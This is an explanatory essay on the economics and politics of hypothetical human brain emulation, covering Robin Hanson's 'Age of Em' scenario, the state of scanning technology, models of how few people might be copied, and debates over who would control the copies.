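# Who Gets Copied and Who Gains Power if Human Brains Can Be Emulated

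## What brain emulation is, and the scenario under dispute

Whole-brain emulation is a hypothetical technology in which a machine would scan a human brain in fine detail and a computer would run a working model of it that behaves as the person would. Nobody has done this for a human, and it is doubtful whether anybody has done it even for a fly. The idea has an economic and political literature because the model would be a file, which people could copy. If one good lawyer could become ten thousand overnight, employers might have little use for the rest of the profession. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has worked out this possibility in the most detail, and he expects copies of a small number of people to do most of the world's work. His critics and fellow theorists argue over who those people would be, who would control the copies, and whether one person, copied often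 enough, could govern everybody else.

An *emulation* is a computer model of one particular human brain that behaves as that person would. Hanson calls it an "em", and older writing calls it an "upload". The *original* is the biological human whose brain was scanned. A *copy* is one running instance of an emulation. Two copies are identical when they part, then diverge as their experiences differ. All copies descended from one original form a *clan*, a word Hanson (2016) uses in *The Age of Em*. A *spur* is a copy made for a short task, perhaps an hour's work, and then ended or retired. *Speed* is how fast a copy thinks compared with a biological human. At a thousand times human speed, a copy lives through nearly three years of experience in one calendar day.

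Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, argued that people could emulate a brain without first understanding how it works. He compared the task to "porting" software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows the language can translate a program piece by piece without knowing why the program works. For a brain, the pieces are small units such as synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Researchers would need a good enough model of how each kind of unit changes state in response to its neighbours. They would then take one brain apart, record every unit, its state and its connections, and build the same network in a computer. If each unit responds correctly, the whole should act as the person did, even if nobody knows how it stores what she knew. Hanson thinks such unit models must exist because ordinary physics and chemistry are local and finite and because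 brain states survive small disturbances.

People could not redesign an emulated mind without understanding how it works, so Hanson assumes that only a limited set of tweaks would be possible. An employer who wanted a better accountant would therefore need to scan a more capable person.

A model can also imitate a person without being an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but its answer to a question about a childhood memory missing from the diary will probably be made up. The report calls this a simulation because only the outputs match. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of the outputs, at some chosen level of detail, so it has a chance of behaving correctly in situations that nobody recorded.

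People dispute whether a copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. The economist Bryan Caplan complained at Econlib (2016) that Hanson's analysis "tacitly assumes" copies to be as human as anyone. The economic argument requires only that a copy behave as the original would, since an employer gets the same contract drafted whether or not the copy is conscious.

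### Four things a copy can do that a person cannot

Raising and training a surgeon takes decades, but a copy of one needs available hardware and starts out knowing everything the surgeon knew when copied. Hanson's 1994 essay concludes that the population of copies could grow as fast as factories turned out hardware, if someone paid for it and nobody stopped it. A clan can also train one member and then copy her, which spreads the cost of training over every copy, as a software company spreads the cost of writing a program over its sales.

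In *The Age of Em*, copies can afford to back themselves up at least every five minutes of their own experience, so a copy whose hardware burns loses only what came after the last backup. Hanson likens this loss to forgetting a party after drinking too much. He also expects minds to grow inflexible after a few centuries of experience, at which point a clan can retire its old members and start again from a younger backup.

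A copy can run faster on more hardware or slower on less, and its running cost is roughly proportional to its speed. If the hardware, energy and cooling for one hour at human speed cost *c*, a copy that runs at *s* times human speed for *t* hours costs about *c* × *s* × *t* and experiences *s* × *t* hours. Each hour it experiences therefore costs about *c* at any speed. A firm with a thousand hours of work can get it done in an hour for about the same price by hiring a thousand copies at human speed or one copy at a thousand times human speed. A retired copy running at a thousandth of human speed costs about a thousandth as much per year as a copy at human speed.

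Hanson expects the proportion to hold for at least a factor of a million above and below human speed. This is an engineering estimate, and no emulation exists to test it. It looks less certain at the fast end, because a faster mind needs proportionally faster links between chips. Zanichelli and colleagues name those links, along with memory, as the main hardware bottleneck for simulating mammal-sized brains.

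### From a 1994 essay to a book

Hanson published his essay in *Extropy*, a small magazine for enthusiasts of radical technology, after nine years of work in AI research. The essay already described the population explosion, the fall in wages and the clans, which he then called copy families. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, both at Oxford, wrote *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap of what scanning and running a brain would require. Zanichelli and colleagues take their distinction between simulation and emulation from the roadmap and describe the field of that time as largely theoretical. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-run effects of AI, moved the subject towards power in a 2010 paper on "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members accept deletion for the group's aims. Hanson published *The Age of Em* in 2016, and the revised edition of 2018 added four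 sections and 18 per cent more text. In 2026 he presented the scenario in a talk, *The Age of EM*, at a Foresight Institute meeting in Puerto Rico.

### What the scenario assumes

Nearly every claim in this literature depends on four conditions. An emulation must be able to do the original person's job. It must also be cheap, and Hanson's threshold is a copy that costs no more than the median human worker. Markets in labour, loans and hardware must be competitive and lightly regulated. Finally, ordinary human-level AI, which engineers build or train without scanning anybody, must not have taken the jobs first.

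Light regulation is the premise that readers most often mistake for advocacy. Hanson's stated reason for it is methodological. For each uncertain detail, he assumes either the likeliest value or one simple enough to support further analysis, and he gives competitive markets with low regulation as an example. Supply and demand give definite answers in such a market, whereas the answers under regulation depend on which rules governments adopt. He discusses laws against copying as a variation on his main scenario, but doubts they would work because enforcing a global limit would require global surveillance. The 1994 essay adds that a ban in one country would mostly let another country go first.

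This is a fair reason to choose a starting point, but it isn't evidence that the world would be lightly regulated. The 1994 essay itself predicts that voters would react badly to competition from what it calls "machine-people".

### Where the technology stands

Hanson says emulation needs three technologies: scans fine enough to record a brain, models of how each kind of cell behaves, and computers powerful enough to run the emulation. These technologies have advanced at different rates.

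Scanning has advanced furthest. A connectome is a wiring diagram of a nervous system down to the single synapse, and the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues finds complete ones only for small animals. About ten exist for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. For the adult fruit fly, researchers have finished and checked the female brain, with some 140,000 neurons, and the male central nervous system, with about 166,000. The largest dense reconstruction in a mouse covers one cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 per cent of the brain. The largest human reconstruction is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of a brain, and researchers have fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. The method is destructive because technicians fix the dead brain chemically and cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick.

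The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva. Even if the cost per neuron fell another thousandfold, mapping one person's brain would cost $8.6 billion.

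The porting argument depends on the cell models, which are the weak point. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly one drives another, and most connectomes contain little molecular information from which to infer this. Recordings of the living brain could fill the gap, but no team has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons simultaneously at single-neuron resolution. The best figures are about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues expect such recordings in whole mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Builders of a human emulation would therefore have to infer each cell's behaviour from its structure, which nobody can yet do reliably.

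The same survey estimates that emulating a mouse brain of 70 million neurons would need 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory per neuron, or one to two terabytes, compared with 288 gigabytes on a top graphics chip. Scaled crudely by neuron count, a human brain would fill the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 such chips. That much hardware is far from "cheap", though chips are improving.

In March 2026, a demonstration by the start-up Eon Systems became the field's first to go viral. It showed a virtual fruit fly that followed a taste cue, stopped to groom itself and then fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim, but Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. The brain model uses very simplified neurons and largely omits learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger. It controls the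 body through a handful of the fly's more than one thousand "descending" neurons, which carry commands from brain to body. These neurons steer controllers already trained to imitate walking flies. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objected that such a capable body model could make even random signals look like fly behaviour. The foundation, which promotes emulation research, also asks whether an upload carries one individual's memories, which the fly model does not.

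*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, August 2026) came close to testing that objection experimentally. The team connected the worm's 302-neuron connectome to a simulated fly body, randomly assigned the body's sensations to the worm's sensory neurons, and trained a separate network to turn the worm's motor activity into leg movements. The hybrid walked like a fly. The paper concludes that realistic behaviour on one task is no evidence of a faithful brain model. It also argues, without testing, that a randomly wired network would have worked as well as the worm's.

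The labour-market argument requires only that an emulation behave like the person it copies, but it must do so in whatever situations arise in a job. So far nobody has a test for matching behaviour across such a range of situations, even in flies.

### Would emulation come before human-level AI?

The 1994 essay made the order of arrival explicit. Its section "If A.I. Is Hard" supposes that computers match the brain's power well before anyone can program them to match its intelligence. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson judged from past progress that ordinary AI would be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrived. *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, estimates the gap. It assumes that human-level AI would take three centuries at past rates, or twenty doublings of the world economy at fifteen years each. If emulation arrives halfway, ten doublings remain.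 An emulation economy that doubled every month would complete them in ten months, but fast copies would live through at least ten centuries in that time, which Hanson thinks is long enough to count as an era.

Everything there depends on the three centuries. Hanson guessed that emulation would arrive within about a century, and the FAQ *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Sandberg's median as 2064. Ordinary AI would have to stay below human level for almost four more decades for emulation to arrive first, even on Sandberg's date. That is hard to defend in late 2026. Emulation has reached, on a generous reading, part of a fly, while ordinary AI systems write software and draft contracts. Hanson's essay used contract law to show how copies of one worker could take over a labour market.

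Hanson has since offered an argument that does not depend on emulation coming first. In *Why Age of Em Will Happen* (Overcoming Bias), he argues that old technologies last a long time where jobs and tools are varied, as walking has survived beside cars. Human brains lose work to computers partly because they are stuck in biological hardware that does not improve. Emulation would put brain software on the same chips as its rivals, and it could regain some of the work people had lost. Even 10 per cent of world income, he writes, would keep his book relevant. He raised his estimate of the chance that the book will prove a useful guide from at least 5 per cent to 80 per cent, and offered to bet at even odds. However, his claim does not specify what share of income copies must earn or by when, so a bet would first need to settle both.

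The central question is whether AI advances by many small, separate gains. Hanson grants that artificial software could displace emulations quickly if one team found a few key insights that produced a system able to do nearly all mental work, but he calls that prospect "pretty crazy". He also expects artificial software to remain modular and brains to remain better at integration. Today's general-purpose models are hard to reconcile with this view, since one trained system handles many unrelated tasks and laboratories build such systems by broadly similar methods. These models could crowd out emulations even if they came from several teams. Hanson has sounded less committed elsewhere. The reply *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as expecting the next great economic transition to come from AI, "perhaps in the form of brain emulations, but perhaps also in more alien forms".

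Shulman always treated emulation as a transitional stage. The abstract of Shulman (2012), *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, presents it as one possible route to general AI, in which copies multiply, run fast and then build more capable successors. In the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon called emulation "not a stable resting point" and asked whether anyone could make it come first as a safety strategy. In the later interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he described much the same explosion of labour without the need for brain emulation, with a workforce that grows from millions of scientists and engineers to "billions and trillions on the compute and AI software side".

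A more recent assessment, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, goes further and doubts that emulations will ever compete with purpose-built AI at mental work. It argues that they would be valuable mostly in one narrow case, where a global moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature. If that is right, copied workers are most likely to appear in a world that has deliberately held back ordinary AI. Such a world would have strong international controls on computing, so it would be odd for it to leave the copying of people to a lightly regulated market.

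## Why a labour market might copy only a few hundred people

Employers today hire good, average and mediocre lawyers because the best lawyer can only work so many hours. If employers could copy her, they would no longer need to settle for anyone else. Hanson builds on this point to argue that copies of a few hundred people could do most of the world's work. Even if the conditions of his scenario hold, the argument depends on how much better one worker must be than the next best before employers stop hiring the next best.

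### The contract lawyer

Hanson's 1994 essay considers a contract lawyer who is already an emulation. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, and the copy would start from scratch with only the original's memories and skills. Hanson supposes she doesn't care whether the world contains more people like her. She might agree if she expects the copy to find its life worth living, which depends on whether its income would cover some minimum standard of living.

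The copy needs no savings, because a lender can pay for its computer. Hanson gives no figures, but suppose that legal work pays $50 an hour, that running a copy costs $1 an hour, and that the lawyer thinks a copy would want $4 more to live decently. The copy could pay a lender up to $45 an hour and still be glad to exist. Lenders would finance copy after copy on those terms. Each new copy adds to the supply of legal work and pushes its price down. The copying stops only when pay falls to the lowest income at which the lawyer would still agree to be copied.

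Many emulated lawyers might turn down such offers. Hanson argues that a few willing ones would be enough, so long as they are too numerous to conspire to keep wages high. Pay for legal work would then fall to roughly the lowest wage that any capable lawyer accepts. Lawyers who want more would lose their work, even though the total number of lawyers would have risen. A large fraction of contract lawyers would be copies of the same woman.

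In a footnote, Hanson specifies that he means wages per product, not per hour. A lawyer who accepts $3 an hour and drafts one contract an hour needs $3 per contract. A lawyer who insists on $5 an hour but drafts two contracts in that time needs only $2.50 per contract, so she gets the work. Workers can therefore compete through greater skill or a willingness to live on less.

The same process can spread from law to other trades. If no emulated person has worked in a trade, and it pays more than a copy's minimum plus the cost of learning it, lenders can finance copies to learn it. One clan of quick learners could enter dozens of occupations this way.

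### How a small edge becomes a large clan

Suppose that copies differ only in skill, and that every copy will work for its running cost of $1 an hour. Suppose also that one lawyer's work is a perfect substitute for another's, so clients care only about how many sound contracts they receive. If copies of the best lawyer draft one contract an hour, competition pushes the price of a contract down to $1. Copies of a lawyer who is 2 per cent less productive would earn 98 cents an hour, which is less than their running cost. Nobody makes them, and the best lawyer's clan takes the whole market.

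Among biological workers, a slightly worse lawyer earns slightly less. In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson contrasted this with an economy of copies, where he said small gains in efficiency would displace far more workers.

Real workers are not perfect substitutes. One lawyer writes better leases and another writes better merger agreements. Economists describe this with the *elasticity of substitution*. If the price of Anna's work rises by 1 per cent relative to Ben's, and employers then use *k* per cent less of Anna's work relative to Ben's, the elasticity is *k*. Perfect substitutes have an infinite elasticity. A textbook formula shows how the elasticity affects the size of clans. The numbers below are only illustrative, since nobody can measure an elasticity between copies that don't exist.

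Let a person have productivity *a* and *n* copies, so that her clan produces *a* × *n*. The formula combines the work of all clans into a total *Y*, measured in dollars (the sign ^ means "to the power of"):

*Y* = [sum over all clans of (*a* × *n*)^((*k* − 1)/*k*)]^(*k*/(*k* − 1))

One more copy of her adds this much to the total:

*Y*^(1/*k*) × *a*^((*k* − 1)/*k*) × *n*^(−1/*k*)

The amount shrinks as *n* grows, because employers already have plenty of her kind of work. Lenders pay for more copies until it equals the running cost, *c*. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives:

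*n* = *Y* × *a*^(*k* − 1) ÷ *c*^*k*

*Y* and *c* are the same for everybody. The number of copies of each person is therefore proportional to her productivity to the power *k* − 1, which gives these ratios:

| Elasticity | Copies of the better worker for each copy of the other, with a 2% edge | With a 10% edge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 7 | 12,500 |
| 500 | 20,000 | 450 billion billion |

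Every copy in this model earns its running cost, so a better worker has more copies but gets no extra pay per hour. Hanson makes the same argument in a passage of *The Age of Em* that Caplan quotes at Econlib: employers can have as many of the most skilled copies as of any other kind, so skill earns almost no premium. Inequality in the number of copies is also different from inequality in wealth. Replying to a critic, Hanson pointed out that his 1994 essay discusses only the number of copies, not wealth among uploads.

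The table compares two people, but the rest of humanity competes too. Suppose that ability follows a bell curve, that scanning is free, so all 8 billion people are available, and that each standard deviation of ability raises productivity by 10 per cent. (The standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average.) Each further standard deviation then multiplies the number of copies of a person by the same factor. The copies' ability therefore follows a bell curve with the same spread as the population's, but with an average (*k* − 1) × ln 1.1 standard deviations higher.

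At an elasticity of 10, the curve moves up by only 0.86 standard deviations. The typical copy would come from someone moderately above average, and the thousand most able people alive would supply about one copy in 100,000. For them to supply half of all copies, the elasticity would have to be about 55. At an elasticity of 100, about ten people would supply most copies. If a standard deviation of ability raised productivity by 30 per cent instead of 10, the top thousand would supply half of all copies at an elasticity of about 21. So talent alone produces Hanson's result only if people differ a great deal in productivity or can replace each other very easily.

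Fixed costs, like differences in talent, favour copying only a few people. Hanson told io9 that the wage for each type of job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete. Suppose that scanning and training one person costs $10 million, and that an hour of work would otherwise sell for a dollar. A clan that sells a billion hours must add one cent an hour to its price to recover the $10 million. A clan that sells ten million hours must add a dollar, which doubles its price.

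These costs could limit the number of clans even if everybody were equally able. Suppose that copies earn $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of today's world economy, and that clans keep a tenth of it to pay for scans and training. That would pay for a million clans at $10 million per person, but only about 1,200 at $8.6 billion, which is what mapping a brain would cost after another thousandfold fall in price. The number would grow with the economy.

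### Hanson's estimates

Hanson has given several figures. In the 1994 essay, he wrote that billions of copies of "the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost every job, but only if scanning a brain costs far more than copying a scan, or if hardware is so cheap that even the earliest copies run very fast. In slides for his talks, he gives a figure of fewer than about 300 clans. On *The Jim Rutt Show*, he said that most copies would come from the few hundred most productive of perhaps ten billion people. In the introduction to *The Age of Em*, most emulations are copies of the thousand people best suited to the jobs, and in the summaries on Hanson's site for the book, the thousand most productive clans earn most of the wages. The book also considers a variation with many more viable clans.

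These are round numbers for somewhat different circumstances, but even the largest would mean enormous clans. If a trillion copies were divided among a thousand clans, each clan would have a billion members on average.

Hanson defended a number in the hundreds most explicitly on Overcoming Bias, by comparing clans with firms. He cited a study of market shares for 506 food brands in one large US urban market and 665 sporting goods brands nationwide. For each product category, the study fitted a power law, which describes how quickly brands become rarer as their size increases. When the power is below one, a few of the largest brands hold most of the market. The power was below one in 83 per cent of the 48 categories with a statistically significant estimate. Hanson expects a few clans to dominate each occupation in the same way.

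His post uses a power of one half as a typical value. If clans followed that rule exactly, their size would fall with the square of their rank, so the second would be a quarter as large as the first and the third a ninth. The largest clan would make up about 61 per cent of its occupation, and the top three about 83 per cent. The total number of clans would depend mostly on how many occupations need a different best person. With three leading clans in each of a hundred such occupations, there would be three hundred.

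The comparison is weak evidence. Brands owe some of their size to advertising and shelf space, which have no obvious equivalent in the hiring of lawyers. The study also left out every brand with less than 1 per cent of its market, so it cannot show how much business goes to the many small brands. Hanson guesses that no clan would hold more than about a third of all copies, because leading one occupation doesn't bring control of the others.

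### The best of eight billion or the best of a thousand

Hanson's argument usually assumes that employers can choose from everybody alive. The thousand ablest of 8 billion people are one in eight million, and on a bell curve they all lie more than about 5 standard deviations above the average. If employers had only a thousand ordinary volunteers to choose from, the best of them would probably lie only a little more than 3 above it. If each standard deviation raises productivity by 10 per cent, this gap of about two makes the world's best roughly 21 per cent more productive than the best volunteer. At an elasticity of 100, copies of one of the world's best would then outnumber copies of the best volunteer by about 160 million to one. At an elasticity of 10, the ratio would be between five and six to one.

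The early market would look more like the group of volunteers. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to use people at the peak of their careers, few of whom would agree to that. He also expects fierce competition for jobs to begin by the time a thousand people have been emulated, when almost nobody else would have been scanned.

Choosing from everybody also requires knowing who the best people are. Suppose that scanners test all 8 billion people and take the top thousand scores, but the test has a correlation of only 0.5 with productivity on the job. Those thousand would average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean in productivity, somewhat below the best person a perfect test would find among a thousand volunteers. Trials of actual copies would be more informative than a test, but somebody must pay for the scan first. The estimate also assumes that productivity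 still follows a bell curve this far from the average, and nobody has good data on one-in-eight-million workers.

### What going first is worth

Early originals might keep their lead even over better people who are scanned later. In his 1994 essay, Hanson mentions that the early originals could have much more experience and lower costs, and that employers would already know what they could do. If he is right, employers might still be copying a fairly ordinary group of early volunteers long after anyone could be scanned.

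The cost of scanning protects early originals mainly from newcomers who are only slightly better, or in occupations with little work to sell. Suppose the newcomer who is 21 per cent more productive produces extra output worth 20 cents an hour. An $8.6 billion scan would then pay for itself after 43 billion hours of work. A million copies working twelve hours a day would do that much in just under ten years of their own experience, which would take less than four days at a thousand times human speed. A newcomer with only a 2 per cent edge would need about ten times as many hours, and in a small occupation she might never repay the loan.

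Experience is also a limited advantage, because minds grow inflexible with age. At a thousand times human speed, a useful life of three centuries lasts less than four months, so a clan that began a year before its rival will already have restarted from a younger backup with less experience. After the first few months, each of the older clan's working copies would know little more than each of the newer clan's. Hanson also expects later scans to use young people who learn better, which would give later originals another advantage.

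An advantage in reputation might last longer. In *The Age of Em*, the top thousand clans know each other well and discriminate against rarer ones. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson compares this to the life of foragers, who dealt mostly with people they had known for years. A stranger who is 5 per cent more productive gains nothing if employers want a 10 per cent discount to hire someone unfamiliar.

The strength of these advantages also depends on which of the three technologies arrives last. If computers are the last to become good enough, Hanson expects a broad transition that people see coming. If scanning comes last, he expects a narrow transition that people still see coming. If cell models come last, he expects a narrow transition that takes people by surprise. Cell models are the weakest of the three today, so his scheme suggests a surprise transition for which only a few originals are ready.

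Hanson argued in 1994 that political delay would increase inequality, because computers would keep improving and the first copies would start out faster and cheaper to run. This was part of why he wanted to speed up the technology. However, he argues on Overcoming Bias that the advantage of moving early has shrunk with each great economic transition, partly because people have got better at sharing information. If that trend continues, delay would increase inequality less than he feared.

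### What could spread the work more widely

The most obvious obstacle to a market of a few dozen people is that jobs need different talents. The best surgeon is unlikely to be the best negotiator, so a thousand varied jobs could support a thousand clans or more. Hanson partly accepts this, so he expects clans to dominate particular occupations. But clans can also learn new trades, and the limited tweaks that he thinks possible might fit one mind to several jobs, so variety may mostly slow the concentration of work in a few clans. In *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, he predicts that the top clans will slowly take a larger share of jobs and capital, partly because employers will learn which clans are best at which work.

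Creative work may suffer if everybody thinks alike. Hanson concedes that a large family of copies could be at a disadvantage in creative trades, although he thinks a member of a million-copy family would try hard to be different from the rest. In *The Age of Em* he expects teams to mix thinking styles and each social setting to include only one member of any clan. This rules out an economy of one clan, but it does little to rule out an economy of three hundred clans. Three hundred people can form about 1.4 billion billion different teams of ten, and employers could copy the best of those teams as often as they liked.

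The objection is stronger for science and the arts, where progress may depend on someone no employer would have thought to choose. Hanson expects innovation to matter less in an economy of copies, because most growth would come from making more workers and machines. If he is wrong, rare minds would be worth more than his argument implies.

Much of a worker's value comes from knowing a particular workplace. Hanson noted in 1994 that people learn most jobs by watching and working with colleagues, and that early copies would have to do this among biological colleagues at human speed. Suppose a newcomer is 2 per cent more productive than the incumbent, but works at half her full rate until she has learned the job. Over a fifty-year career, replacing the incumbent raises total output only if the learning takes less than about two years. If it took longer, many slightly less productive workers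 would keep their jobs until they retired, when the better clan would fill the vacancies.

This protection is weakest where thousands of workplaces need the same knowledge, because one copy can learn the job and then be copied for all of them. It is strongest in a job that exists only once, such as running a particular family firm.

Clans might also limit their own numbers. Hanson suggests that some would let a central body control copying, so that they could charge more than the cost of one extra copy and recover what they spent on training. This gains a clan little if other clans' workers are perfect substitutes for its own. The clan with a 2 per cent lead can charge just under $1.02 for work that costs it $1, because at $1.02 the next clan can afford to enter.

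Where workers are imperfect substitutes, clans can charge more than cost. In the textbook formula, the most profitable margin is 1 ÷ (*k* − 1), where *k* is the elasticity of substitution. That is 11 per cent at an elasticity of 10 and 1 per cent at 100. If every clan adds the same percentage, they all shrink in proportion and their relative sizes don't change. Charging more spreads work more evenly among clans only if the largest clans add a higher margin than the others.

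The blog Bayesian Investor, in its review of Hanson's book, asked how far wages would settle above subsistence if clans could restrain competition somewhat. A reply under the review, evidently Hanson's, put the typical figure at 10 per cent. If that whole margin came from clans restricting their numbers, the elasticity would be about 11, which is much too low for talent alone to concentrate the work in a thousand people. The two estimates can still be consistent. A clan with a large share of its occupation has a stronger reason to limit its numbers, because its own copies drive down the price of all its work. Some of the margin might also come from individuals refusing to work for less.

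Customers may not want to depend on one mind, since its copies would make the same mistakes. A trick that fools one copy of an auditor would probably fool all of them, and a grievance could lead the whole clan of copies to strike. Hanson worries about nepotism within clans and thinks employers would need strong rules to suppress it. But clans would have good reasons to police their members. Hanson expects them to be legally liable for what their members do, and he suggested in 1994 that lenders might refuse a whole family after one member deliberately defaulted. Cautious buyers could also divide their work among several clans. If every buyer gave each clan at most a third, each occupation would need at least three clans, or ten under a limit of 10 per cent. Even such limits would leave room for only a small fraction of the people alive.

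Whether there are thirty clans or a thousand matters for predicting what such a society would be like. Hanson often infers what copies would be like from what productive people are like on average. Caplan complained at Econlib that this generalises from humans at large to "a tiny hand-picked sub-sample". A reader reviewing Hanson's book on Hardcover wrote that individual peculiarities would matter more than general trends if everybody descended from several hundred people. If 60 per cent of suitable candidates have some trait, the share among a thousand clans of equal size would almost certainly fall between 57 and 63 per cent. Among thirty clans, it could easily be from 42 to 78 per cent, and the range would be wider if a few clans were much larger than the rest.

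## Who would control the copying, and what kind of person that favours

If copies of a few hundred people did most of the world's work, those people's character would matter as much as their skill, and it would depend on who decided which people to copy. Copies might own themselves, so that nobody could copy them without their consent. Lenders might in effect decide by choosing whose copies to finance. Or owners might hold copies as property, as companies hold software today, and copy whomever they liked. Hanson mostly writes about consent and lending. Caplan expects ownership, and he thinks owners would want workers about as docile as farm animals.

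### Copies who own themselves

If work goes to whichever capable person will do it for the lowest pay, copying selects for attitudes as well as skill. Hanson concluded in 1994 that copying would favour capable people who accept low wages and "value life even when life is hard".

Among ordinary parents and children, selection for values takes many generations, because children inherit their parents' values only loosely. A copy starts with all of the original's preferences, and clans can multiply quickly, so most of the selection could happen in the first few rounds of copying, among values that people already have. Hanson expected any later change to go only as fast as values drift with age or adapt to extreme circumstances.

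The market would also favour people who are willing to end their copies. Suppose that running a copy on a speculative job costs $1, and that one job in ten pays $20 while the rest pay nothing. A clan that stakes $1,000 on a thousand jobs gets back about $2,000 and ends about nine hundred copies that ran out of money. A clan that can't bear to end a copy turns the jobs down and keeps its $1,000. After ten rounds of reinvestment, the first clan would have about a thousand times as much as the second. No market would offer bets that good for long, but smaller advantages would also compound.

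Spurs make the effect much larger. In *The Age of Em*, they do most of the labour because using them cuts costs by a factor of two or three, so a clan whose members refused to make spurs would have to charge at least twice as much as its rivals. If each standard deviation of ability raises output by 10 per cent, as in the earlier examples, the clan's members would have to be more than seven standard deviations above the average to make up the difference, and nobody alive is. If Hanson's cost estimate is right, a calm attitude to ending would matter more than talent.

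Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, doubts that spurs would go along with this, since each is a full emulation with its own identity. The doubt has some basis, because the person who agrees to make a spur goes on living, while the spur has to end and may feel differently an hour later. But clients would soon learn which clans' spurs balked, because a clan can start its thousandth spur from exactly the same state as its first, and those clans would lose work to others. The reviewer adds that a rebellious spur would have little computing time to save itself.

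Hanson expected people who made copies just for companionship to multiply quickly and then run short of money, while people reluctant to copy themselves would hold a shrinking share of wealth. In the long run he expected selection to favour whoever earned the highest return on what they spent, whether on copies, new skills or leisure. Leisure and other comforts would survive only if they made copies work better. He thought the desire for children might be the hardest to change, although a child would be a poor investment when anyone could copy a trained adult.

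### Lenders who choose whom to finance

Hanson expected lenders to speed up the selection by seeking out the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values", because they would be the most likely to repay. A copy who decides that life isn't worth living at the going wage stops repaying. Pliable values help because the job may change or turn out worse than expected.

However, lenders' interests differ somewhat from those of the copies. A person who finds the work tolerable is a good borrower, but so is an optimist who wrongly expects to, provided the lender can make the copy keep paying. Lenders would therefore end up copying both kinds of people.

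How long a copy stays in debt would depend mostly on the size of its clan. Suppose again that scanning and training one person costs $10 million, and that each copy has ten cents an hour to spare after its running costs. If a million copies split the debt, each owes $10 and can pay it off in just over a week of twelve-hour days. If only a thousand split it, each owes $10,000 and needs about twenty-three years at the same hours, even without interest. A copy who owes that much and can't easily change employers is close to being property.

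Hanson also thought someone could try a drug or a form of torture on a copy, then go back to the saved version and try something else, until the copy's values changed as the person wanted. He did not advocate this, and he suspected that people already vary enough to make it unnecessary. But he thought that if it worked, someone would probably do it.

### The predicted personality

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects this competition to favour people who are smart, gritty, conscientious, mindful, agreeable, extraverted and emotionally stable, as well as married, religious and early risers, because such people are more productive. They would put work before leisure, perhaps working twelve hours a day. As a group they would be about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Most would have lived through fifty years or more, the age at which he expects productivity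 to peak, and would be calmer and more trusting than the young and less likely to lie or commit crimes.

Hanson, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, says that he drew on dozens of articles about what correlates with productivity at work. Those articles are about ordinary workers, whereas his scenario requires people more than five standard deviations above the average. Even a weak correlation would matter if it held at that extreme. If a trait had a correlation of 0.2 with productivity, people five standard deviations above average in productivity would average one standard deviation above in the trait, and about 85 per cent of them would have more of it than the typical person. With a correlation of 0.1, the figure would be 69 per cent. Whether such correlations hold among the most productive people alive is unknown.

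Some of the traits may also be valuable because of present circumstances. Early risers may do well because offices open in the morning, but a copy in virtual reality can have its morning at any hour. Marriage is harder to judge. If steady workers simply find it easier to marry, most originals would be married, but each copy would leave the spouse behind, and an employer would gain nothing by helping it find a new one.

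The long working day has better support. Hanson notes in *Caplan on Age of Em* that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, or about six twelve-hour days. These were whole populations that nobody had selected for long hours.

In his review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made the bleaker prediction that employers would drug copies and edit out desires such as sex until they thought only about their work. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that removing these distractions would also remove useful abilities. He argued that breaks raise output, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love can help people form alliances. His example was Alexander, who holds a demanding job and still writes long essays.

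A reader who commented under Hanson's reply argued that an edited emulation would take over an industry if it did the same work with 10 per cent less processing power. That follows from Hanson's account of competition, in which small savings are enough to displace whole clans. Employers would eventually remove any part of a mind that they could remove without harming the work. Hanson's answer holds only if there are few such parts, which nobody can yet test, or if people understand brains too poorly to remove them.

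### Caplan's docile workforce

Caplan (2016) thinks the most productive people alive are the wrong model for who would be copied. He asks why employers who could choose anyone wouldn't copy "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". He writes that the "entire analysis hinges on which people get emulated", and that no standard theory covers that question.

In a fuller version of the argument, Caplan later said that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. Ordinary humans would choose which brains to copy and what conditions the copies woke up to. If they acted only out of self-interest, they could enslave the copies, and choosing docile people to copy would make this easier. As the economy grew, treating copies better would cost more and more, and docile copies would be unlikely to organise a revolt. He concluded that a large majority of copies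 would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality".

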